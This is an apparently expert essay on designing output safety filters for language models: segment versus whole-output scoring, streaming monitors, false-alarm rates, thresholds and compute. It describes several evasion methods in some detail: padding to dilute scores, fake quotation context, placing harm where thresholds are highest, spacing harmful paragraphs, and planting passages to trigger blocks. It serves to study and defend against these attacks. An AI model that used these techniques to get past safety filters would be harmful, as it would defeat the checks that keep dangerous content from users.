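The opposite error occurs when a harmless passage looks alarming by itself. A newspaper may quote a threat to report on a trial, and a leaflet on preventing overdoses has to mention overdoses. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) deals with people who repeat a hateful phrase to oppose it. One of its examples is a commenter who says they deleted an insulting post and quotes the insult. Earlier researchers had identified such mentions as a source of false alarms in toxic comment classifiers.

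A filter needs context to raise the score of a harmful combination of segments and to lower the score of a quotation. Lowering scores based on context is much harder to reconcile with resistance to padding, because padding is also harmless text that lowers a score.

### Rules that count and combine segments

The multiple instance literature has several alternatives to the standard assumption, some of which Foulds and Frank explain with a locked door and a chain of keys. Under the standard assumption, the door has one lock, and the chain works if any key opens it. Under the presence-based assumption, the door has several different locks, and the chain needs a key for each. Under the threshold-based assumption, some locks are repeated and each key works only once, so the chain needs enough keys of each type. Under the count-based assumption, a chain with too many keys also fails.

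Let $n_c$ be the number of segments of type $c$ in an output, and let $C$ be the set of required types. The threshold-based rule is

$$n_c \ge t_c \quad \text{for every } c \in C,$$

where $t_c$ is the number required. Setting every $t_c$ to 1 gives the presence-based rule, and having only one required type then gives the standard assumption. The count-based rule adds an upper limit $z_c$:

$$t_c \le n_c \le z_c \quad \text{for every } c \in C.$$

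The last column of this table assumes that the filter identifies each segment's type without using its surroundings.

| Rule | Harmless illustration | Can added segments undo a positive verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A waterfall picture has at least one region showing a waterfall | No |
| Presence-based | A beach picture has sand and water | No |
| Threshold-based | A traffic jam has many cars | No |
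| Count-based | A string quartet has exactly four players | Yes, by exceeding an upper limit |
| Collective (every segment counts equally) | A class's average mark | Yes, by dilution |

(Foulds and Frank use "collective" for this last rule only, a narrower sense than Carbonneau and colleagues give it.)

A filter can therefore detect some combinations and still resist padding. But someone has to specify or learn which types are dangerous together, and those types may be common. Many chemistry textbooks name hazardous compounds in one chapter and describe laboratory procedures in another. A presence-based rule could flag the whole book even though the procedures are unrelated to those compounds.

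Foulds and Frank also describe a rule by Scott and co-authors that can take account of context that excuses a harmful segment. A bag is positive if it has instances close to at least $r$ of $k$ "target points" and to no more than $s$ "repulsion points". A designer could make insults a target point and signs of quotation a repulsion point, so that a quoted insult passes. But an attacker could then get a real insult past the filter by adding those signs.

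Training a network to follow one of these rules is also harder than training it to follow the standard assumption. *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* recommends two networks as a sound basis, but both are limited to the standard assumption, and the paper notes that few options exist for anything more complex. *Kernel Self-Attention in Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) offers networks for presence-based and threshold-based problems, in which instances can influence one another. A developer would still have to check that such a network hasn't learned to pass harmful input because it also contains some harmless instance.

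### Judging each segment within the whole exchange

A developer can give the classifier the whole conversation and let it learn combinations instead of writing a rule for them. Cunningham and colleagues tested this approach against people who were paid to break it. In their older design, one classifier judged the user's prompt and a second, smaller one judged the answer without access to the prompt. Scattered requests and disguised answers got past this design, partly because each classifier judged only its own half of the exchange.

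The replacement, called an exchange classifier, is a single model that first classifies the prompt, then classifies each new part of the answer together with everything before it. The researchers used the existing prompt classifier and gave it the answers too, without training it specially for this.

The attackers looked for a method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model. The older design had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, or 0.0187 per thousand. The exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, or 0.0089 per thousand. Four of the older design's vulnerabilities worked on all eight questions, and attackers took an average of 27 hours to find them.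 One of the exchange classifier's vulnerabilities worked on all eight, and attackers took 100 hours to find it.

A rate based on two events is very uncertain. If the two systems were equally strong, chance would produce a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time. A later system, which used two exchange classifiers in a cascade, had 5 vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, almost the same rate. Combining its results with those of the first exchange classifier lowers that probability to about 8%, but this is only a rough guide because the later test used newer classifiers, different questions and different rewards. Expert attackers outside the paid programme found methods that worked broadly against the cascade, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

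The two designs also differed in more than context. The exchange classifier judged answers with a larger model than the older design did, used about 50% more compute overall, and protected Claude Opus 4 instead of Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the protected model matters much, since earlier work found that robustness depends largely on the classifier. The size of the classifier is a more serious alternative explanation. More blocking doesn't explain the result, because the exchange classifier refused 0.038% of production traffic, compared with 0.073% for the older design. I think context helped, but we can't tell from this test how much.

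A filter that sees the user's question may also learn to judge the question and ignore the answer. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, but only one becomes harmful partway through. Their first model flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs, both in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe one. When it flagged a harmful answer, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harm began.

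This happened because nearly 98% of the harmful answers in the training data were harmful from the first token, so the model could do well without using the answer at all. The researchers trained a copy of the model on 106,043 more answers, which included both safe and harmful answers to the same prompts. About half of the harmful ones began safely. They then averaged the two models' weights. The average F1 score on six benchmarks rose from 72.8% to 83.6%, and false positives fell by 38%. But averaging also undid part of the improvement in detecting harm that starts midway through an answer, which a filter must be able to detect to withstand padding.

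### Streaming filters and the text not yet written

A streaming filter classifies an answer while the model is still writing it. It usually has the prompt and all the earlier text, but not the text that comes next.

In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) built a streaming content monitor that scores every token and stops the answer once it has flagged $k$ tokens. This is a threshold-based rule with one required type. To make the training labels, they had a language model mark harmful sentences, then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful.

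During training, a second scorer judges the complete response. If $c_{\text{hol}}$ is its score and $c_{\text{tok}}$ is the highest token score, part of the training loss is

$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\ln(1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}}\,c_{\text{tok}}).$$

With $c_{\text{hol}} = 0.9$, this loss is 1.66 if the highest token score is 0.1 and 0.09 if it is 0.9. Training therefore pushes the monitor to find at least one harmful token in any response that is harmful as a whole. The developers remove the second scorer before deployment, so the monitor needs complete responses only during training.

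The largest version of the monitor had a macro F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses) of 97.5%. A classifier built on the same base model and given complete responses scored 92.8%. When the researchers applied that classifier to unfinished responses, its score fell to 78.6%, and it wrongly flagged 37% of the harmless ones. A classifier that works well on complete responses evidently can't simply be run on unfinished ones. At the two smaller sizes, the monitor and the complete-response classifier scored almost the same.

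The monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average. This is weak evidence of how it would handle padding, because the harmful responses averaged only about 400 words and the harmful words were spread fairly evenly through them. The monitor could also stop long harmless answers, because it stops a response once it has flagged $k$ tokens, and the count never resets. Raising $k$ increased precision from about 84% to 98% and reduced recall from about 99% to 91%. But if the monitor wrongly flags one token in a thousand, a harmless answer of 10,000 tokens would get about ten flags, enough to stop it at any value of $k$ the researchers considered.

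*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tries to make up for missing context by predicting the rest of the answer. It builds on the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model, a token-by-token filter that might block an answer at the word "overdose" even if the answer is about prevention. When the filter flags an answer, a second component predicts roughly how it will continue, reasons about the whole and classifies it separately. The system blocks the answer only if both components classify it as unsafe.

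In tests with GPT-4o writing the answers, the system reduced wrongful refusals of sensitive but harmless requests from 28.4% to 7.2% and the success rate of attacks from 17.2% to 12.5%. Without the prediction step, wrongful refusals went back up to 28.7%, but attack success stayed low at 12.0%. The lower attack rate came from extra training of the token-by-token filter. The prediction step can only cancel alarms, so it can't catch attacks that the filter misses.

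A filter that waits for the end of each sentence has a little more context to use. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the question and all the text so far at the end of every sentence, and holds back each sentence until it passes. On the WildGuardTest benchmark, SentGuard flagged 88.7% of harmful responses within two sentences and wrongly flagged 4.5% of harmless ones at some point. The token-by-token Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 52.8% within two sentences at a similar false positive rate of 4.0%. The two models were also trained differently, so checking by sentence rather than by token may explain only part of the gap.

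But a filter can raise an early alarm because it is judging the question, before the answer contains anything harmful, as the first HaloGuard 2.0 model did. Early detection scores can't be used to distinguish this from a correct judgement of the answer unless the test also includes safe answers to the same questions.

*Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a filter to estimate how harmful the likely continuations of an unfinished text would be. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines evidence from several layers of the network at each token and accumulates it over tokens, which could help detect harm that builds up gradually.

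### Why context and resistance to padding conflict

All these streaming filters use earlier text, so a long harmless opening can lower their scores, as padding did with Qwen3Guard-Stream. Scoring each segment independently avoids this, but it can't connect a detail in the opening with a procedure 5,000 words later.

The conflict is milder for combinations than for excuses. A designer can let context raise a segment's score but never lower it. If $s(x)$ is the score of segment $x$ alone and $s(x \mid c)$ is its score in context $c$, the filter can use

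$$s'(x, c) = \max\big(s(x),\ s(x \mid c)\big).$$

Padding can't push this score below $s(x)$ as long as it leaves the segment intact. A passage that is harmful by itself stays detectable, and the filter may also catch harmful combinations of passages. But a quoted insult still gets the high score it would get alone, so this rule doesn't prevent false positives on quotations, news reports or medical advice.

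To allow quotations of harmful text, a filter has to let the surrounding text lower the score without letting padding do the same. A good classifier could learn the difference, because an introduction refers to the quotation and unrelated padding doesn't. But an attacker can write a false introduction. Whether context should lower the score depends on the type of harm. Quoting an insult to condemn it changes its effect, but working instructions for a weapon are just as usable inside quotation marks. Lenin and colleagues label answers on this principle, so an answer that opens with a refusal or disclaimer still counts as unsafe if a harmful procedure follows. A developer could therefore score dangerous instructions in isolation and use context only for categories such as hate speech.

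Training a filter to tolerate sensitive material can also make it miss harmful content. In an early experiment, Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching harmful ones. The false positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points because the model began classifying whole topics as safe.

### Combining narrow and wide views

Overlapping windows are the simplest compromise. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a filter for prompts, gives the example of 1,024-token windows that start every 512 tokens. Any combination that spans up to about 512 tokens fits inside one window. For harm spread more widely, the design adds a slower pass that runs separately and doesn't delay the response.

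Windows of several sizes would cover wider combinations. If the sizes double from 128 words upwards and each window overlaps half of the next one of the same size, two related paragraphs that span 600 words always fit inside a 2,048-word window. In general, the smallest window guaranteed to contain a combination is less than four times as long as the combination's span, unless the span is very short. Padding before or after the two paragraphs can't dilute them beyond that, however long the text is, but padding between them can because it increases the span. This is a calculation, not a test result. Jin and colleagues tested image regions of three sizes, including the whole picture, but they were looking for explicit content that is recognisable in a single region.

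HaloGuard 2.0 saves compute on long answers by scoring only two windows, one at the start and one at the end. Its training inputs were at most 2,048 tokens long, so the two windows cover about 4,000 tokens. In a 10,000-token answer, nearly 6,000 tokens in the middle would not be scored.

Another option is to give each window a short summary of the rest of the text. *Contextualized Early Detection of Online Firestorms* (2026) tests a related method for detecting sudden waves of outrage in Reddit threads. A language model assesses each chunk of a thread, and a final call judges the whole thread from a condensed version of those assessments. An output filter faces a harder problem, because an attacker can choose details that seem too ordinary to include in a summary. A summary of a long, dull text could also make a harmful passage seem more innocent than it would alone. Giving each window only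 the user's question, instead of a summary, avoids some of these problems, but the attacker also writes the question.

The remaining option is to run a segment scorer and a whole-output scorer together and block the output if either flags it. If the segment scorer is monotone, any output it flags will still be blocked after padding is added, even if the padding lowers the whole-output score. The combined false positive rate is at most the sum of the two separate rates, so an operator who can accept 0.1% could allow each scorer 0.05%. Each scorer then needs a higher threshold than it would if used alone.

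Chen and colleagues tested a version of this, using chunks as a backup for a whole-text guard, but they tested it on padding and not on harmful combinations. Cunningham and colleagues suggest pairing an exchange classifier with an output-only one, but they tested the exchange classifier alone.

Their production system combines two scorers, a probe and a guard model, but both have access to the whole exchange. For suspicious exchanges, it averages their logits, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the guard. On recorded attacks, averaging a probe with a guard model worked better than using either alone, partly because their errors overlapped less than those of two guard models. But in an average, a low score from one scorer can cancel a high score from the other. If the probe gives a logit of 3 and padding has lowered the guard's to −4, the result is −0.15, slightly on the harmless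 side. The exchange would still be blocked if a harmful score from either scorer were enough. FreoStream has the same weakness in a stronger form because it requires both verdicts to be "unsafe", so an attacker needs a wrong verdict from only one of its two components.

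## How many false alarms does scoring every segment cause?

A segment scorer that rarely errs on a single segment can still block a large share of long harmless outputs, because one mistake anywhere is enough. Suppose the filter wrongly flags each harmless segment with probability $a$, independently of the others. It passes an output of $n$ harmless segments only if it passes all of them, which has probability $(1-a)^n$. The false positive rate for whole outputs is therefore

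$$1-(1-a)^n.$$

If the filter's false alarm rate per segment, $a$, is 0.1%, it blocks 9.5% of harmless outputs with 100 segments and 63% of those with 1,000. When the false alarm rate for whole outputs is small, it is close to $na$ for $n$ segments, so doubling the length roughly doubles it. To keep that rate at $r$, an operator needs $a$ to be about $r/n$. For a rate of 0.05% over 100 segments, $a$ must be about 0.0005%, or one mistake in 200,000 segments.

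Operators need rates this low because harmful outputs are rare. In the earlier example, a filter catches 80 harmful outputs among a million harmless ones. If each output has 100 segments and $a$ is 0.1%, the filter also blocks about 95,000 harmless outputs, so only one flag in 1,200 is correct. If the false alarm rate for whole outputs is 0.05%, it blocks 500, and about one flag in seven is correct.

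False alarms add up even faster when the segments are tokens. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that detect when a language model gets stuck in a repetitive loop against one that raises alarms at random. To keep its alarms to 5% of normal responses, the random monitor could flag only about one token in 10,000.

### When mistakes come in clusters

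Segments in the same output aren't independent, since they share a topic and a vocabulary. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives limits that hold without assuming independence. If each of $n$ segments has a false alarm rate of $a$, the rate for whole outputs is at least $a$ and at most $na$ (or 100%, if that is lower). For 100 segments at 0.1% each, it lies between 0.1% and 10%, so the 9.5% calculated by assuming independence is close to the worst case.

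When false alarms cluster in one kind of writing, a filter blocks fewer harmless outputs overall but can become useless for that kind. Suppose 1% of harmless outputs are toxicology reports, and the filter wrongly flags 10% of their segments but none in other harmless outputs. The average false alarm rate per segment is still 0.1%. With 100 segments per output, the filter blocks about 1% of all harmless outputs, including nearly every toxicology report. It would block 9.5% if each segment had the same independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm.

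Innocent uses of alarming words can cause false alarms. Lenin and colleagues found that their filter reacted to "shoot" in text about photography, and a photography manual may use the word on every page. In one of Gao's tests on AI agents that read text containing planted instructions, a text-based monitor raised false alarms in 2.7% of cases overall but in 14.3% of those involving the messaging program Slack. Both figures come from the same two false alarms, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure it reliably.

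### False alarms in chunked guards

Chen and colleagues made the best measurements of how false alarms grow. They ran their chunked guards on harmless samples padded with Wikipedia text. This table shows the percentage of these texts that the guards wrongly flagged, averaged over six guards.

| Length of text | 64-word pieces | 128-word pieces | 256-word pieces | 512-word pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
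| 256 words | 21.8 | 17.8 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| About 1,000 words | 30.8 | 24.9 | 20.8 | 16.6 |
| About 4,000 words | 44.3 | 35.2 | 27.8 | 22.2 |
| About 16,000 words | 64.2 | 48.9 | 39.1 | 29.7 |
| About 32,000 words | 75.5 | 57.7 | 45.4 | 34.9 |

The rates start high because the harmless samples come from safety benchmarks, many of which include requests that sound dangerous. They would presumably start much lower on ordinary traffic. The growth down each column is more informative, since it comes mostly from added encyclopedia text. That growth may be an underestimate, because guard models had already screened the text, though some of it evidently got worse scores from a guard model when it was split differently.

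False alarms grow more slowly with the number of pieces than they would if every piece carried the same independent risk. With 64-word pieces, going from 4 pieces to 16 adds false alarms as if each extra piece had a 1% chance of causing one, but going from 256 to 512 adds them as if that chance were about 0.15%. The mistakes therefore seem to cluster in certain texts, in certain guards, or in both. The maximum-based Gemini probe of Kramár and colleagues also had far fewer false alarms on million-token prompts than its error rate on short prompts would predict if errors were independent.

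F1 barely differs between small and large pieces because it gives false alarms too little weight on these texts. At about 32,000 words, 64-word pieces had an F1 of 76.1% and 512-word pieces had 77.5%, although the small pieces caused more than twice as many false alarms. An operator who chose the piece size by F1 could easily pick one that causes too many false alarms to be usable on real traffic.

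Chen and colleagues' router avoids the worst settings by choosing a chunk size for each text length. On the padded samples, the share of harmless texts that passed fell from 83.1% without chunking to 70.6% with it. Sharpening the guards' attention instead of chunking reduced the share to 78.1%. On one set of padded responses, chunking lowered the share from 73.7% to 68.5%, but on another it rose from 75.2% to 76.3%. The router never overturns an "unsafe" verdict, so this rise probably comes from texts on which the original guard gave an unreadable answer, which the scoring counts as an error.

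### Setting the threshold on whole outputs

The guards in these tests used their ordinary verdicts, without adjusting for the number of segments. An operator with access to the scores can control the false alarm rate better by collecting long harmless outputs, recording the highest segment score in each, and choosing a threshold that only an acceptable share of those scores exceeds. This accounts for clustering without modeling it. De Negri and colleagues set thresholds this way for their loop detectors. With a target of 5%, the false alarm rate on new responses to similar prompts was between 4.5% and 5.6%.

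Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, add a statistical guarantee. If $k$ of $m$ harmless outputs in the calibration set trigger an alarm, they accept a threshold only if

$$\frac{k+1}{m+1} \le r.$$

The false positive rate is then at most $r$ on average over possible calibration sets, if the outputs in use resemble those in the set. For a rate of 0.05%, the operator needs at least 1,999 harmless outputs, even if none of them triggers an alarm. Gao uses a stricter guarantee, which holds with a chosen level of confidence. At 95% confidence, the same rate requires about 6,000 harmless outputs. Splitting a few long reports into thousands of segments doesn't meet this requirement, because segments from the same report aren't independent.

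The guarantee no longer holds when the traffic changes. In Gao's agent test, thresholds meant to cause at most 10% false alarms caused between 18.7% and 20% for the main monitors. The calibration outputs also have to be as long as those in use. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), a study of AI-text detectors, shows that length matters even for filters that average. For one score, a threshold chosen on long text missed some AI-written text when applied to short text. The study attributes part of the difficulty to noise, which shrinks as an average covers more tokens. When a filter takes the maximum instead, more text gives the noise more chances to cross the threshold.

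If outputs vary in length, a single threshold also makes false alarms more likely on long outputs than on short ones. Suppose 99% of outputs have 10 segments and 1% have 1,000. If segments are independent and the overall false alarm rate is 0.05%, the filter wrongly blocks 0.025% of the short outputs and 2.5% of the long ones, so half of all false alarms come from 1% of the outputs.

Calibrating the threshold limits false alarms but increases misses, sometimes by a lot. When a scorer rates some harmless passages above harmful ones, no threshold can fully separate the two. One of Gao's monitors ranked attempts well, with an AUROC of 0.922, yet detected none of 38 harmful cases at the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues caught nearly all harmful answers on one dataset with a scorer trained for it, but fewer than 80% on another with Llama Guard.

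### Thresholds that rise with length

An operator could give longer outputs a higher threshold, so that a fifty-page report is no more likely to cause a false alarm than a short reply. But an attacker who pads an output would then raise its threshold and regain some of the advantage that segment scoring removed.

How much it gives back depends on the highest scores that harmless segments get. Suppose the share of harmless segments with a logit above $t$ is $e^{-t}$. To keep the rate for whole outputs at $r$, the threshold has to be about

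$$t = \ln\frac{n}{r}.$$

For a false alarm rate of 0.05%, the threshold is 9.9 with 10 segments and 14.5 with 1,000. The filter therefore catches a harmful passage with a logit of 12 in a short output, but misses it once padding brings the total to 82 segments. Each tenfold increase in length raises the threshold by about 2.3, and the required gap in attention pooling grows at the same rate. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution instead, the threshold rises more slowly, from 3.9 to 4.9 standard deviations above the mean over the same range.

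With a constant threshold of 14.5, padding gives an attacker no advantage, because the filter misses this passage at every length. The rising threshold does no worse against an attacker who pads to the maximum, and it still catches people who don't pad. To catch the padded passage as well, the operator has to keep the threshold below 12 and accept more false alarms on long outputs.

A streaming filter doesn't know how long the output will be, so it can only raise the threshold as the text goes on. Schirmer and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for each step as future work. An attacker could exploit a rising threshold by asking for the harmful part at the end, where the threshold is highest.

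### Smoothing and requiring several hits

Averaging neighbouring tokens removes isolated mistakes, but it can also hide a short harmful phrase. If four tokens in a 16-token window have a logit of 8 and the other twelve have −4, the average is −1, so a filter with a threshold of zero misses the phrase. Smoothing therefore works better for detecting long harmful instructions than short harmful answers, such as a name or a number.

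Requiring several flags works in a similar way, but it matters whether they have to be close together. If segments are independent and $a$ is 0.1%, a filter that needs two flags anywhere blocks 0.46% of harmless outputs with 100 segments but 26% of those with 1,000. Li and colleagues use this kind of rule, stopping an answer after $k$ flagged tokens. If the two flags must be adjacent, the rate at 1,000 segments is only about 0.1%. In practice, neighbouring segments tend to share whatever caused the mistake. If half of all false flags spread to the next segment, requiring adjacency removes only about half of the false alarms.

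The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a rule that needs two consecutive flagged tokens. Lenin and colleagues use the same idea but add an exception, because a rule that needs a long run of flagged tokens can never catch a very short harmful answer. They warn that average benchmark scores don't reveal this failure, since few test answers are that short. Their English filter stops an answer if two consecutive tokens score at least 0.70 or any single token scores at least 0.975. Their multilingual version needs three tokens in a row, so it cannot flag an answer of one or two tokens.

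Requiring two adjacent hits is riskier when segments are paragraph-sized, because a complete set of instructions may fit in one paragraph. An attacker can also put harmless paragraphs between harmful ones so that no two harmful paragraphs are adjacent.

### A second look at flagged segments

The filter can send a flagged output to a more accurate classifier instead of blocking it immediately. If the first classifier flags 9.5% of harmless outputs and the second clears 99% of those, the final false positive rate is about 0.1%. *PGuard* (2026) describes a filter in which a lightweight classifier scores every token of all traffic and a reasoning model judges only flagged content. In the production system of Cunningham and colleagues, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a guard model and the system refused 0.05%, so the second check cleared more than 99% of what the probe flagged.

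Requiring a second classifier to confirm each alarm raises the operator's computing costs and misses some harmful outputs that the first would catch alone. If each classifier catches 95% of harmful outputs and their errors are independent, the pair catches about 90%. The larger risk is that if the second classifier reads the whole output, padding can lower its score and cancel a correct alarm. Padding has less effect if the second classifier sees only the flagged segment, a few neighbouring paragraphs and the user's question. That is often enough context to recognise a photography manual, though an attacker can still write misleading text beside the harmful passage.

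### Refusal rates in production

A filter can score every token and still refuse little everyday traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic output filter that scores each token in light of the text before it and stops the answer as soon as one score crosses the threshold. An early prototype, tuned for robustness against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's chat service. A later version for the same subjects refused about 1.74%.

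A version restricted to chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The researchers had chosen the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms within set limits, such as an increase of at most 0.5 points on multi-turn WildChat conversations. The classifiers affected harmless chemistry questions more noticeably, as one would expect if mistakes cluster by subject.

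Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% rate over a month of real traffic in a shadow deployment, where a filter runs without affecting users. The design probably improved less than the drop from 0.38% suggests, because their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, and they counted queries rather than conversations. The 0.38% and 0.05% rates also include any correct refusals. Most everyday replies are presumably short, so neither rate is a good guide to how often these filters would block a fifty-page report.

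The refusal rate also depends on how much inconvenience a company will accept. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some probably harmless requests, and made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, quotes the company's estimate that the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

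Biologists were among those most affected. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company expected many false positives for legitimate users in that field and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. It sent blocked requests to a less capable model, which makes a false alarm less disruptive than a refusal. By September 2026, biology had one of the lowest false positive rates of any category, according to an Anthropic support page.

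### Removing only the flagged segment

A segment scorer also identifies which part of an output looks harmful, so the operator could remove that part and deliver the rest. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of segments, users then lose 0.1% of their harmless text on average, whether an output has 10 segments or 1,000. In a harmless 1,000-segment report, that is about one segment, whereas blocking the whole report if any segment is flagged would give a 63% chance of losing all of it. Because each mistake removes less text, the operator could also use a lower threshold.

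This works only if the flagged segment contains all the harm. Instructions may continue into the next paragraph, which might score just below the threshold. Even a small leak can matter. During Sharma and colleagues' red-teaming, a bug let through up to 128 tokens after the filter flagged an answer. One report based on this bug initially looked like a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on most questions. Filters trained on labels for whole outputs are a particular concern because they can correctly flag an output while giving the high score to the wrong passage.

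Removal also shows an attacker exactly which passage triggered the filter, so they can ask for it again in different words. It can damage harmless text too, since a program with a missing function may not run, and a safety leaflet without its warning about mixing chemicals is worse than no leaflet. Marking the gap helps with the leaflet but gives the attacker the same information. Lenin and colleagues leave the response to the application, which can stop the answer, replace the rest with a safe completion, or let the answer finish and send it for review. Review suits long reports that nobody needs immediately, but it doesn't prevent harm if the user receives the text first.

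### Deliberately caused false alarms

A segment scorer's resistance to padding also makes it easier to trigger on purpose. If harmless text can never lower the score, one inserted passage that scores above the threshold will get an otherwise harmless output of any length blocked. A whole-output scorer is less vulnerable because the surrounding harmless text lowers the overall score.

Someone other than the user can insert the passage. Language models increasingly work with web pages, documents and the output of other programs, and Lenin and colleagues point out that these contain text the user never wrote. Someone who doesn't want an assistant to summarise a critical article could add an alarming passage to a page that the assistant will quote. If the answer repeats the passage, the filter may block the whole summary. Even a harmless passage would work if the filter reliably mistakes it for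 a harmful one.

Removing only the flagged segment largely defeats this attack, because the user still gets the rest of the summary. A second check can also help if the classifier recognises the passage as an irrelevant quotation, although the filter should still block dangerous instructions that an answer quotes. An operator can instead remove suspicious passages from retrieved documents before the model reads them.

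## How much computing does scoring every segment take?

The amount of computing depends mostly on what produces the segment scores. Running a separate guard model on every segment of a long text typically takes a few times as many tokens as running it once on the whole text. A probe scores every token with almost no extra computing, because it uses activations that the monitored model has already produced.

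### Counting the tokens

Suppose a guard model reads a text of $L$ tokens in $n$ windows of $W$ tokens each. Every window also needs a copy of the policy prompt, the instructions that tell the guard what counts as harmful. If the prompt has $P$ tokens, the guard processes about

$$n(W+P)$$

tokens, compared with $L+P$ for one pass over the whole text.

A text of 32,000 tokens splits into 63 windows of 512 tokens without overlap, the last of them half full. If each window needs its own copy of a 400-token prompt, the prompts add 25,200 tokens, for a total of 57,200. Processing the whole text in one pass, with one copy of the prompt, takes 32,400 tokens, so the windows take about 1.8 times as many. If each window overlaps half of the next, there are 124 windows and the ratio is about 3.5.

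This table gives the ratio for other window lengths. In the last column, the guard processes the prompt only once.

| Window length | No overlap | Half overlap | Half overlap, prompt processed once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 4.1 | 8.1 | 2.0 |
| 512 tokens | 1.8 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 2,048 tokens | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.9 |

Token counts make windows look more expensive than they are, because each token costs more to process in a long text. In an ordinary guard model, every token attends to all the tokens before it, so the work of attention grows with the square of the length. For a model with $N$ parameters, $\ell$ layers and $d$ numbers per token in each layer, one pass takes roughly

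$$2NL + 2\ell d L^2$$

operations. With 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and $d = 4{,}096$, attention adds about 53% to the cost of one pass over the whole text, but less than 2% to the cost of a 512-token window with its prompt. Measured in operations, the windows therefore cost only 1.2 times as much as one pass without overlap, and 2.3 times as much with half overlap. Above about 50,000 tokens, windows without overlap are cheaper than one pass. Models that restrict attention in some layers save less this way.

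Stronger protection can take far more computing. Starting a window at every token resists padding wherever the harmful passage falls, but the example text would need 31,489 windows and nearly 900 times as many tokens as one pass. Using windows of many sizes, from 128 tokens up to the whole text, would take about 16 times as many tokens as one pass, even if the guard processed the prompt only once.

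### Caching, parallel windows and early stopping

In a model that processes text from left to right, the computation for the prompt doesn't depend on what follows it. The operator can store the result and reuse it for every window, which is called prompt caching. With caching, windows without overlap in the example take the same number of tokens as one pass and about a third fewer operations. With half overlap, they take about 1.3 times as many operations. Caching doesn't help with instructions placed after the segment. It also can't remove the extra computation from overlap, because the results for a token depend on where its window starts.

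If the guard scores each window separately, it can process all of them at the same time. This doesn't reduce the amount of computing, but with enough hardware the user waits only as long as one short window takes.

Under the any-segment rule, the guard can also stop as soon as it flags one window. This saves very little computing on ordinary traffic, since nearly all outputs are harmless and the guard must check every window of a harmless output before passing it. Stopping early saves more if the guard runs while the model is still writing, because the model doesn't have to generate the rest of a blocked answer.

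### Running a guard model on each piece

Chen and colleagues found that their chunked guards used 1.44 times as many tokens as one ordinary run on the same text at 256 words, 2.86 times as many at about 4,000 words, and 2.94 times as many at about 32,000. Sharpening the guards' attention took between 1.48 and 1.76 times as much computing as an ordinary run. Both sets of figures include the ordinary run that the router starts with.

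A real service would probably use more computing than these averages. More than half of the test texts contained a harmful sample, and the guards flagged some of these on the ordinary run, so the router didn't need to split them. On real traffic, nearly every long output would go on to the second step.

A guard that writes out its reasoning makes chunking much slower. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) points out that a guard writing $c$ tokens of reasoning needs $c+1$ sequential steps to reach a verdict, while a direct classifier needs one. With 63 windows and 200 tokens of reasoning for each, the guard would write 12,600 tokens to check one answer. The paper estimates that reasoning multiplies the computation by at least about $c+1$, but that estimate treats every step as a full pass over the text. Caching greatly reduces the computation in later steps, but the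 delay remains because the guard still has to write the tokens one after another.

### Checking the answer while the model writes it

A streaming classifier can read the answer once, as the model writes it, and keep its intermediate results from one token to the next. This avoids reprocessing the prompt or overlapping windows of text, so scoring every token takes about as much computing as one pass. Lenin and colleagues report that their 0.8-billion-parameter filter takes 0.37 milliseconds per token for each response when one H100 processor handles 64 responses at once. At that rate, checking a 32,000-token answer takes about 12 seconds, spread over the time the model needs to write it.

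Whether the user notices a delay depends on the speed of both the filter and the generator. *Predict, Don't React* divides the time the filter needs for a decision by the time the generator needs for a token. If the ratio is below 1, the filter finishes before the next token is ready and adds no wait. A filter that keeps up with a large, slow generator may fall behind a small, fast one.

The filter of Yu and colleagues needs fewer checks because it runs only once per sentence. The model writes the next sentence during each check, so most of the waiting comes at the start. If the filter rereads everything so far after each sentence, a 32,000-token answer with 1,000 sentences would require it to process about 16 million tokens, 500 times as many as one pass. Caching the results for earlier sentences reduces this to roughly one pass.

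### Probes on existing activations

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all the layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. Kramár and colleagues likewise estimate that their probes take less than a ten-thousandth of the computing that a language model takes.

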